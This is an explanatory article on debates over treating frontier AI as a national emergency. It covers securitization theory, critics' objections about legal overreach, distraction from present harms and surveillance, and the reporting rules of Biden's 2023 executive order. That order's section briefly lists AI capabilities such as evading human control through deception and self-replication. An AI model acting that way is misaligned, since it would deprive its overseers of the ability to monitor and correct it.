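# Objections to treating frontier AI as a national emergency

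## What it means to treat AI as an emergency

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train such models, which takes enormous amounts of processing power, or compute. These companies mostly keep their best models' trained parameters, or weights, private and sell access to the models. Other developers publish their models' weights. Anyone with enough compute can then run these open-weight models on their own machines, and the developer cannot shut them down.

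Since 2023, officials, campaigners and some AI companies have argued that frontier models could cause a catastrophe, and that governments need exceptional powers to inspect them, slow their development or shut them down. In 2026, the US government used exceptional powers twice, both times against Anthropic. Civil-liberties groups, scholars of AI ethics, open-source advocates, economists and specialists in emergency law have objected. The two sides often argue about different things, partly because "emergency" can refer to a drill, a reporting rule or an order that a president signs overnight.

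### The four parts of a securitizing move

International relations scholars use the theory of securitization to explain how a problem comes to count as an emergency. People come to treat an issue as a threat to survival, and that treatment justifies measures outside normal politics. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the theory its standard form in their 1998 book, *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. As Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains, they kept the traditional view that security is about survival but applied it to five sectors: military, environmental, economic, societal and political. They also asked how people turn an issue into a matter of life and death, whereas earlier scholars had mostly asked what the threats were.

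A speaker, usually someone with authority, claims that something's survival is at stake and calls for exceptional measures, steps that the normal rules would not allow. The threatened thing, which the theory calls the referent object, is classically the state, though it can be an ecosystem or the whole human species. The speaker's attempt is a securitizing move, and it succeeds only if an audience, such as a legislature or the public, accepts the claim. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), a paper that applies the theory to AI, sets a stricter condition, requiring the audience to tolerate the extraordinary response as well as accept the threat.

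The core idea comes from Wæver's *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), which argues that calling something a security problem is a speech act, meaning that saying the words performs the action, as in placing a bet or naming a ship. A state official who invokes security claims "a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block" the danger. This claim is powerful because it puts the threat ahead of other issues, such as schools or taxes, which no longer matter if the state ceases to exist.

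The danger may still be real. To call AI securitized is to describe what speakers and audiences did, and the theory leaves open whether they were right.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, urged world leaders to adopt a governance model to manage the "existential threat" from "runaway development of AI without guardrails." His statement has a speaker (Guterres), an audience (world leaders), and something under threat (presumably humanity). It lacks a clear fourth part, the exceptional measure, because a governance model could be a treaty that diplomats negotiate over ten years without anyone suspending any rules. A call for governments to seize data centers by decree would have included all four parts.

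*High vs. Low AGI* also offers a reason why some claims about AI spread further than others. People who use AI at work or at home can compare a frightening story about it with their own experience. Few people have any experience of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work, so abstract stories about its threat meet little resistance. If that is right, it should worry both sides, because the claims that meet the least resistance are the ones the fewest people can check.

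### Why the theorists preferred ordinary politics, and the reply

Wæver distrusted the security label because the state and its elites ultimately decide what counts as a security problem, so those in power can use the label to gain control over an issue. He compared opposing them to playing against someone who can change the rules mid-game. Calling something a security problem also leads people to think of an enemy and a defense run by the state, which may be a poor fit for a problem like environmental damage.

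For these reasons Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde generally preferred desecuritization, which means moving an issue "out of emergency mode and into the normal bargaining process," and called it the better "long-range option." Hansen (2011), in *Reconstructing desecuritisation*, warns that emergency treatment usually lets officials withhold information, so a public that agreed to it may later lack the facts needed to change its mind. And once an emergency practice becomes an institution, officials no longer have to argue for it.

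The preference reflects the theory's origins. As Duck of Minerva's *Securitization Forum* notes, the theory grew out of the study of Eastern Europe in the 1980s, where people were contesting what their governments did in the name of security. Scholars who start from such cases will tend to be wary of the state.

Rita Floyd, a security scholar at the University of Birmingham, has made the most systematic reply, which is that some threats to survival are real. Floyd, in *Symposium introduction*, starts from the case of a highly lethal infectious disease, where most people would accept emergency measures, and sets out tests for when such measures are morally permissible. The tests borrow from the long tradition of thinking about just war:

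1. There is an objective threat to survival, and its probability is high enough.
2. The thing under threat is worth defending, which Floyd judges by whether it serves basic human needs.
3. Those who declare the emergency sincerely intend to protect it.
4. The expected good outweighs the expected harm.
5. Emergency measures have a better chance of success than less harmful alternatives, ordinary politics included.

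Under further tests, the measures must be limited to the threat, do the least harm possible and respect certain human rights. Officials also have a duty to end them once the threat is gone.

Floyd applied the tests to the British government's response to Covid-19 in March and April 2020. In E-International Relations' *Interview*, Floyd cited excess mortality of over 100 percent in England as evidence of a threat to people. The National Health Service was not threatened as an institution, because it would have survived being overwhelmed. The government had little to gain for itself. The early harms of lockdown seemed small compared with the deaths it could prevent, and lockdown seemed more likely to work than asking vulnerable people to shield voluntarily. Floyd concluded that the first lockdown was permissible but not obligatory, and that it probably stopped being proportionate later, as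 economic damage and delays to cancer treatment increased.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that emergency treatment is always wrong, but it helps much less in settling the AI dispute. Statisticians could count excess deaths in April 2020, whereas the figures for a catastrophe that has not happened are mostly experts' personal estimates. Floyd's first test therefore becomes an argument about evidence, and the fifth becomes an argument about whether ordinary regulation would be enough. The criminologist Ian Loader, replying in the symposium that Floyd introduced, added that officials securitize issues in moments of high anxiety and commonly deny that they are doing so. A checklist is less useful when officials don't admit that it applies to them or don't have time to read it.

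### Threat language and risk language in Washington

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), two researchers at the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, studied how this happens with AI in the United States. Their article, *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in a journal of the Universidad de los Andes in Colombia. They collected 25 texts from US government bodies, technical and scientific organizations and the press, tagged passages with thirty codes such as "adversary" and "regulation", and counted how often each code appeared and which ones appeared together.

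They found two ways of talking about AI. Threat language names an enemy, stresses urgency and justifies exceptional measures. Risk language describes diffuse dangers that nobody can fully remove, and it leads to monitoring, safety margins and regulation. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was mostly risk language, with 20.32 percent of its coded passages classed as "regulation" and 1.60 percent as "militarization". In the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, "regulation" made up 3.34 percent and "militarization" 10.67 percent. That report mentioned China 696 times.

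Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute the difference largely to who is speaking. Defense and security bodies look for adversaries because that is their job, and rivalry with China gives them one. Civilian agencies fit AI to the regulatory tools they already have. Scientists tend to describe AI as a danger to all of humanity, which the theory calls macrosecuritization. The pair also considered whether the president's party mattered, since most of the documents that emphasize threats date from President Trump's first term, but judged the evidence inconclusive.

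The consequences they describe include both harms and benefits. Securitization widens the range of policies that the public will accept. In 2024 a congressional advisory commission on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style program to build AGI, and a government might go as far as justifying mass surveillance to find people developing dangerous technology. States may also use securitization to expand their own power, or race each other with less caution. In the extreme case, one country might strike another's data centers to stop it from pulling ahead. But some national-security measures protect everyone. If a government requires its developers to block help with biological weapons, people in other countries are safer too. If it requires them to guard their models' parameters against Chinese spies, criminals will also find those parameters harder to steal. Risk language can also do harm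 by creating a low but permanent sense of insecurity, which can lead people to accept being watched or to watch themselves.

The counts are decent evidence of how American institutions wrote about AI up to 2024. They do not show that the wording caused any policy, and the section on consequences rests on theory and on analogies with biological weapons. Still, the two authors work for an organization focused on global catastrophes, so their preference for ordinary policymaking does not come from dismissing the danger.

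Their most useful point for the disputes since then is that many AI policies need no securitization. The Biden order required developers of models above a certain size to report on their training and test results, and drug makers and aircraft manufacturers have similar duties. But a system under which the government registers, monitors and controls every model above some level of capability would, in their view, probably need securitization first. Although the Biden order's reporting rule was ordinary in content, its legal basis was unusual, because it relied on the Defense Production Act, a law for mobilizing industry.

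### Preparedness, regulation and emergency power

Three different things go under the heading of AI emergencies, and a person can reasonably support one and oppose another.

Emergency preparedness is the work people do before anything goes wrong, such as writing plans, running drills and setting up channels for reporting incidents. China has the most developed official example. Its Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases, and the authorities have used the scheme for natural disasters, severe accidents and public health incidents. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes how the scheme has come to cover AI. A national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued a response guide for generative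 AI services, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity.

The guide follows the law's four phases, and Zhang and colleagues suggest what AI companies and officials could do in each:

- Prevention and preparedness: companies decide in advance which dangerous capabilities would trigger which safeguards, and share information about threats.
- Monitoring and early warning: they test models regularly and watch for suspicious requests.
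- Response and rescue: they restrict or suspend access to a dangerous model and report to the authorities.
- Recovery and reconstruction: they investigate without assigning blame, then revise the plans and rehearse them.

Zhang and colleagues care most about the first two phases, which they compare to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. They concede that China's existing AI rules mainly target content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes. The system got some use in early 2026, when an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments. Central regulators restricted it at state-owned enterprises and government agencies over data security concerns, and an industry alliance told organizations to be ready to shut down abnormal behavior as soon as they found any.

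In the third phase, preparedness can become something stronger. Google itself decided to pause Gemini's generation of images of people in February 2024, after problems with the results. If a government orders a company to do the same against its will, the question is which law allows the order.

The alternative to emergency treatment is often standing regulation, meaning rules that a legislature or regulator sets in advance and that apply whether or not there is an emergency. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect a year later, imposes similar duties with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose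 models allows two days to report the worst disruptions of critical infrastructure. Reporting rules like these are both regulation and preparedness, which is one reason people confuse the two.

Regulation can be very strict and still be ordinary. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, write that after Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos, even some fairly laissez-faire officials and think tanks in Washington began to consider preapproval, under which a frontier model would need advance official permission. Preapproval would go well beyond anything in SB 53, but developers would know the rule beforehand and could challenge a refusal through the usual channels.

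Emergency power is a legal authority that lets the executive act faster, or with fewer checks, than ordinary law allows. It can be used only after a trigger, which is the event or finding that legally permits its use. The respectable case for having it is that crises are sudden, and a two-chamber legislature that has to deliberate cannot always keep up. Goitein (2025) explains in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* that emergency powers give the president extra leeway until the crisis passes or Congress has had time to act. The classic worry is that having this leeway encourages its use. In *One Emergency After Another*, Diamond (2026) recalls Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that such powers "would tend to kindle emergencies."

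### The main legal routes in the United States

Four bodies of US law come up again and again, and only the first two depend on a president declaring a national emergency.

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 gives the president broad discretion to declare a national emergency. According to Goitein, a declaration unlocks standby powers in 137 provisions of federal law. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* notes that the president must specify which of these powers the government will use, and that courts can review disputes about their legality.

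The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the president restrict foreign transactions after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. It is therefore poorly suited to an American company's model running in an American data center.

The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 lets the president direct industry, or demand information from it, for national defense. The law has always had an expiry date, and Congress recently moved it from January 30 to September 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). In April, a House committee voted 41 to 0 to approve a bill to modernize the act (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*).

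Export controls let the Commerce Department require a license before certain goods, software or technical knowledge can go to foreign countries or foreign nationals. They are permanent law, though officials can quickly change what the controls cover.

### Five objections and who presses them

The critics of emergency treatment make five main objections.

1. Legal overreach: emergency-law scholars and civil-liberties groups argue that presidents stretch statutes meant for sudden crises to cover long-running policy problems that belong to Congress.
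2. Advantage for leading companies: economists and open-source advocates argue that costly controls protect the incumbents, the companies that already lead the market, from newcomers and from free open-weight models.
3. Weak evidence: AI ethics scholars and many open-source advocates argue that forecasts and staged tests cannot carry the weight of exceptional powers.
4. Neglect of present harms: AI ethics scholars and campaign groups argue that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from the damage AI does now, and Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, goes further and treats such talk as the industry's way of defending itself.
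5. Surveillance: civil-liberties groups and open-source advocates argue that governments can enforce limits on AI only by watching chips, cloud customers and researchers.

These groups disagree about how AI should be regulated. An AI ethics scholar may want far more regulation than exists today and still oppose a presidential power to shut models down. An economist who worries about incumbents may dislike a permanent licensing system more than a short, well-defined emergency order, because the license requirement would still be in force in ten years. Even the harshest critics of emergency rule tend to accept that it is sometimes justified. *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers* (2026), by the free-market Americans for Prosperity Foundation, is not specifically about AI. It attacks presidents of both parties but accepts that emergency powers are right for an unforeseen crisis like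 a natural disaster or a pandemic.

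## The 2023 extinction statement and the neglect of present harms

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) counted more than 300 signatories that day. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The center's *Statement on AI Risk* also lists Bill Gates, the congressman Ted Lieu and two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

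The organizers kept the statement short because they thought experts found it hard to voice their worst fears about AI, and a longer text would have given people more to disagree with. That left no room for a policy. In the terms of securitization theory, the signatories named a threat to survival but no exceptional measure to counter it. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war was a hint of one, since governments hold emergency powers for both.

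Political leaders soon quoted the extinction statement. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read it in full to the European Parliament on September 13, 2023. Von der Leyen (2023) then asked for fairly ordinary measures: quick adoption of the EU's AI Act, a global scientific panel like the one on climate change, and minimum international standards. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, quoted the statement six weeks later while announcing a government AI safety institute, as reported in The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023).

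### What the critics objected to

The quarrel started two months before the statement, in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Four researchers who had written "Stochastic Parrots", a well-known critique of language models, replied within days. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) complained that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way. They listed worker exploitation and mass data theft, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

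They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media. But they wanted laws that would make companies document their training data and hold them accountable for their products' output. They also wanted the people affected by AI to have a say, such as immigrants facing "digital border walls" and workers traumatized by filtering the output of AI systems.

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna addressed the extinction statement in a Scientific American essay, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They pointed to wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through management software. Bender was still making the case three years later, telling the BBC that AI companies' warnings belong to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power," as Tech Policy Lab's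 *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports.

The Center for AI Safety had anticipated this objection. In its press release, the center said it was crucial to address harms that people already feel, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, named misinformation and malicious use among them. Some people on the other side also wanted both present and future harms addressed. VentureBeat reported on a counter-statement about AI harms whose signatories included Timnit Gebru. Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser who promoted the counter-statement, cited a policy group that wanted urgent attention for both present harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon."

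The critics' complaint combines three claims: that attention to extinction displaces attention to present harms, that it diverts money and lawmaking, and that it lets companies avoid accountability now. These claims need different kinds of evidence, and people on both sides tend to answer one with evidence about another. How likely a catastrophe is remains a separate question, since even someone who thinks the danger is real could worry that discussing it draws attention away from other problems.

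### Does extinction talk displace concern?

In June 2023, *Nature* ran an editorial telling people to stop talking about AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to the editorial, argues for caring about both.

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an article in the magazine Noema by four AI researchers, one of them a vice president at Google, argues that people and institutions have limited attention, and that because people copy each other's sense of what matters, a whole society can end up focused on one issue. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues compare the case for prioritizing extinction to Pascal's wager, in which the threat of eternal damnation, however unlikely, is supposed to outweigh every earthly concern.

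The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this psychological claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice, and the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance.

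One group of participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Another group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the New York Times to keep the quality of the writing consistent across topics.

Participants then rated possible outcomes of AI. Across the three experiments, the ratings covered capability (could AI cause this?), likelihood (will it happen within ten years?) and impact (how much would it matter?). If the distraction hypothesis is right, people who read about extinction should rate immediate harms lower than the control group did. The table shows the differences. The adjusted P-value allows for the number of hypotheses tested, and researchers conventionally take a value below 0.05 to mean that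 chance is an unlikely explanation.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
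| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven results points toward distraction, and it narrowly misses the threshold. It did not reappear in the larger third experiment, although that experiment had no British participants and so was not an exact repeat. The only clear effect was in the opposite direction. In the first experiment, reading about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing immediate harm. The headlines also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, as intended, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Even so, participants in the third experiment thought existential harms less likely than immediate ones.

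That is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that frightening stories about the future make people less concerned about deepfakes. It is much weaker evidence about politics. Participants read five headlines once, which is far less exposure than three years of news coverage. They could also give both extinction and biased hiring software an eight, whereas a minister who can introduce only one bill has to choose between them.

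The experiments therefore can't show what happens to budgets, lobbying or legislation. Hoes and Gilardi collected some data on support for AI policies and on signing a petition, but their test of distraction uses only the three ratings, and support for a policy doesn't make it law. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, also interprets the result as evidence against distraction in individuals that leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

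### Does it divert money and law?

Richards and colleagues also make the institutional argument that governments can pass only so many laws in a year and funders have to choose what to support. They point out that societies spend little on deflecting asteroids, a known extinction risk, because the odds are low and other problems are more pressing. They are happy for some research on extinction to continue, but they object to calling the risk a "global priority" and ranking it with climate change and nuclear war.

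Critics also have a better argument, which doesn't depend on scarce resources. Some rules meant to prevent a future catastrophe would make present problems worse. If regulators restrict the open release of models and training data to stop a runaway AI, outsiders will find it harder to inspect AI systems and small firms will find it harder to compete with large ones. A larger budget wouldn't fix these problems, because the rule itself causes them.

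AlgorithmWatch, the campaign group that also published Kayser-Bril's article, makes the fullest case about money. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) take long-term risks seriously but object to making superintelligence the sole focus. They report that Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in the effective altruism movement, has directed $336 million to AI safety research. They also trace Open Philanthropy's influence in Washington, where a fellowship it funded placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy.

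The figure is large, but it doesn't show that the money would otherwise have gone to present harms. A funder that gives to AI safety out of worry about the far future might well have spent it on pandemics instead. Loi and colleagues give no matching total for research on present harms, so it is hard to say how lopsided the funding is. The Senate example shows access, which matters, but they don't name a bill that changed because of it.

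Loi and colleagues' deeper argument concerns the arithmetic of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions. A longtermist may compare options by expected value, multiplying the size of an outcome by its probability. If a trillion people could live in the future, a policy that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million saves a million lives in expectation, which is more than almost any program against wrongful arrests or biased hiring could promise. With a large enough future population, reducing extinction risk always outweighs addressing present harms. They conclude that such a framework can't treat the two kinds of harm as comparable, because "one framework is designed to override the other."

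This objection works against people who reason that way. It doesn't obviously work against the statement, whose signatories ranked extinction alongside other risks and made no calculation. A person can also want governments to try to prevent extinction, as they do nuclear war, because many people alive today would die.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, go further and write that the catastrophe narrative is already "creating political lock-in effects." Lock-in usually means that early choices become hard to reverse. Their examples are:

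- Von der Leyen's speech in September 2023.
- Bengio's appointment in 2024 to chair one of the working groups on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.
- SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests and made large developers liable for catastrophic harm.
- The alliance between Elon Musk and President Trump, and the ties of the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen to Vice President JD Vance.

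These examples vary in strength. Bengio's appointment is the strongest, because it gave a prominent signatory of the statement a hand in drafting rules. But California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which is close to the opposite of lock-in. Andreessen is an odd example of someone spreading fear of AI, and Loi and colleagues themselves cite his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* as an example of the optimistic camp. The claim also appears in the paper's introduction, while the research itself is a review of 81 academic papers. Loi and colleagues found little in those papers about infrastructure or the power of large technology companies. That may be a fair complaint about the field, but they had selected only papers whose main subject was existential risk.

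The most useful official case is Britain's AI Safety Institute. Sunak set it up in 2023 to examine everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, as quoted in LBC's *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle insisted that its work wouldn't change, but his department said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group on technology and society, was among the objectors in The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

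Kyle said in a written statement to the UK Parliament that the institute's work had never focused on those subjects and that the department was dealing with them. This is hard to reconcile with what Sunak had promised. The institute, a public body, started with present harms in its remit and later lost some of them.

But extinction was not the stated reason. Kyle's letter to a select committee (UK Parliament, 2025) listed the institute's concerns as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Fraud and child sexual abuse are present harms. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* also announced a new team on criminal misuse, to work with the interior ministry. Concerns about national security and crime pushed bias off the list, and a government can adopt those priorities without believing that AI could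 cause extinction.

### Does it let companies off the hook?

Kayser-Bril contrasts AI executives with tobacco executives. In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and agreed to respond to the evidence about smoking by saying that more research was needed. Other industries copied them. On Kayser-Bril's account, AI executives are doing something new by volunteering that their products might end civilization. Even the nuclear industry, which has caused real catastrophes, always played down the risk.

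Loi and colleagues argue that companies have a financial motive to warn publicly about extinction. Such warnings cost them little, while rules on discrimination or data use cost them money immediately. If AI stays under control, companies keep their profits, and if it causes extinction, lost profits won't matter. An essay in The Nation on the 2023 statement noted that OpenAI's Sam Altman had signed a warning about extinction and also threatened to pull the company out of the European Union over regulation. Hanna and Bender add that when AI executives met President Biden in the summer of 2023, they came away with voluntary commitments that the pair call "toothless."

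Some of the signatories' behavior looks self-serving. Musk signed the March letter calling for a pause, and Kayser-Bril observes that none of the executives who signed it then paused. The suspicion remained in June 2026, when Anthropic said the world should have the option of slowing frontier AI and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute treated the remark as one more attempt to "manufacture public trust."

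The claim that the industry warned about extinction to avoid regulation is hard to sustain because the industry never had one strategy. Meta's leaders did not sign the statement, and its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, argued that current problems deserved full attention. The Noema essay has four authors, one of whom works for Google. If warning about extinction is a way to avoid regulation, then by the same logic so is dismissing it. Many signatories were also academics with no AI company to protect. Kayser-Bril doubts that there was a secret meeting like the one in 1953 and thinks it more likely that executives saw a story that worked and adopted it, which is plausible but still a guess about motives.

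A stronger case would identify a rule or penalty that companies escaped because officials were thinking about extinction. Kayser-Bril comes closest by claiming that von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning, praised the American companies' "voluntary rules" a few seconds later, and within months pushed to weaken the AI Act. Kayser-Bril gives no source for the last claim, and the speech doesn't support this account well. Between the warning and the praise, von der Leyen called for the AI Act's adoption "as soon as possible." She wanted companies in Europe to commit voluntarily to the act's principles until it came into force.

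Gebru and colleagues also argue that talk of "powerful digital minds" makes the machine sound like the one doing the harm, a point that doesn't depend on any theory about motives. If people think an AI system decided to reject a loan application, they may forget to ask who built it, who sold it and who chose to use it. The 2026 review on anthropomorphism also says that such framing can hide human decisions, though it calls for more research on how much it contributes to distraction. This argument seems the hardest part of the accountability claim to refute, and it applies to companies that boast about their models as much as to those that warn about them.

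### The weakest premise

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, tried to write the whole objection down as a formal argument. Their version has two premises:

1. Talk about existential risk from AI has four effects: (a) it increases hype and investment, (b) it leads technology executives to dominate policy discussions while they push for self-regulation, (c) it leads AI companies to frame public debate around future risks, and (d) it leads politicians to aim legislation at future AI.
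2. If it has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harms that AI causes today.

The conclusion that such talk distracts follows logically from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the group isn't neutral, but readers can still check its reasoning.

They find little support for the causal claims in the first premise. Investment in generative AI rose to $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 figure, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy discussions in their day, without predicting the end of the world. Companies still respond to present embarrassments, as Google did when it suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people. The California governor who vetoed SB 1047 also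 signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems.

They dispute the second premise, arguing that attention to one cause doesn't always come at the expense of another. Interest in AI ethics held steady or grew as talk of extinction spread. But they concede that some distraction is possible. For instance, a regulator focused on bias might make companies clean up their training data, which could do nothing to reduce the risk of extinction.

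The first premise is the weaker one because it depends on four separate causal claims, and the critics' only evidence for most of them is that events happened around the same time. The second premise is fairly safe by comparison. If executives did run the policy debate and politicians did write laws mainly for future machines, present harms would probably have received less attention.

However, the rebuttal is incomplete. A governor who signs deepfake bills has clearly not forgotten about deepfakes, but nobody knows how many more such bills would have passed without the extinction debate. Richards and colleagues also don't need the first premise, because their argument requires only that time is limited and that some rules conflict. Swoboda and colleagues concede that such trade-offs may exist.

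### Security as cover for the state's own AI

Most of these critics focus on companies, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, worries at least as much about the government. Its analyst Matthew Guariglia testified to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity on June 4, 2026. Guariglia (2026) doesn't use the language of securitization, but the testimony supports an argument that the other critics mostly miss, which is that when officials treat AI as a security matter, their own uses of it become harder to see.

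Intelligence agencies classify what they do, and AI vendors keep their training data and methods confidential. When an agency buys a vendor's model, both kinds of secrecy apply, so a person the system has wrongly flagged may be unable to find out what it did or why. Independent auditors can't check the system, and Congress may not hear about its mistakes. Guariglia adds that the Pentagon is deploying models without the rigorous testing that earlier administrations carried out.

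AI surveillance is a concrete harm. Following one person used to take a lot of work, which protected everyone else from being watched. A language model can now combine website visits, social media activity and phone locations to infer that someone attends a particular mosque, even if no official had grounds to suspect that person. If the inference is wrong, an overworked analyst may approve it anyway.

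Guariglia therefore wants Congress to rewrite the rules on classified information, stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, and reform Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the National Security Agency (NSA) compel companies to hand over communications. The EFF also opposes requiring developers to get the government's permission to release a model. Gebru and colleagues, who want binding duties on the companies that build these systems, might not support all of these positions.

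Defenders of treating AI as a security matter can reply that spying needs secrecy, and that agencies were overclassifying documents long before the 2023 extinction statement. Both points are fair, and Guariglia accepts that AI analysis has legitimate strategic uses. The testimony also contains more examples of AI mistakes in ordinary settings, such as invented court citations, than of mistakes inside classified systems. This is to be expected if the secrecy works, but it leaves the size of the problem unknown.

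Before the current generation of AI, the NSA found flaws in widely used software and kept them secret so that it could exploit them for surveillance. Criminals and hostile states obtained some of the agency's tools for exploiting these flaws, including EternalBlue, and used them. Guariglia expects this to happen again and more often, because AI makes such flaws easier for everyone to find.

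## President Biden's 2023 order and the reach of the Defense Production Act

On October 30, 2023, five months after the extinction statement, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Most of the order gave federal agencies instructions on AI, but Section 4.2 required private companies to report information under the Defense Production Act (DPA). People argued mainly over the use of the DPA as the legal basis, because the act also contains much stronger powers.

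### What developers had to report

The order covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that perform very well at seriously dangerous tasks or could easily be modified to do so. The text in the Federal Register (2023) gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from using those abilities.

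Within 90 days, the Commerce Department had to require companies that were building such models, or planning to, to report on:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from physical attack and hacking;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company did in response.

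Until the government wrote its own testing guidance, companies also had to share the results of any tests they had run on their models for risks involving biological weapons, hacking, influencing events and self-replication. Anyone who acquired or owned a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total power. Developers had to report "on an ongoing basis", a phrase that caused much of the later trouble.

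Under the order, whether a company had to report depended on computing power. The interim threshold for a model was 10²⁶ arithmetic operations over its whole training. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, it was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. The threshold for a cluster was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. Running at full speed, a cluster of that size would reach the main model threshold in 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days, though real training runs are slower.

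These thresholds were high in 2023. Almost a year later, Commerce proposed a permanent reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024) and wrote that the model threshold was still above "all or virtually all models in use." It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters.

Under Section 4.2, a company that filed its reports could train and release any model without a license, and officials had no power to pause a training run, even if the test results were alarming. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), most of them at the Institute for Law & AI, looked for ways to build a full tracking and licensing system out of existing law. They concluded that it would almost certainly need new legislation.

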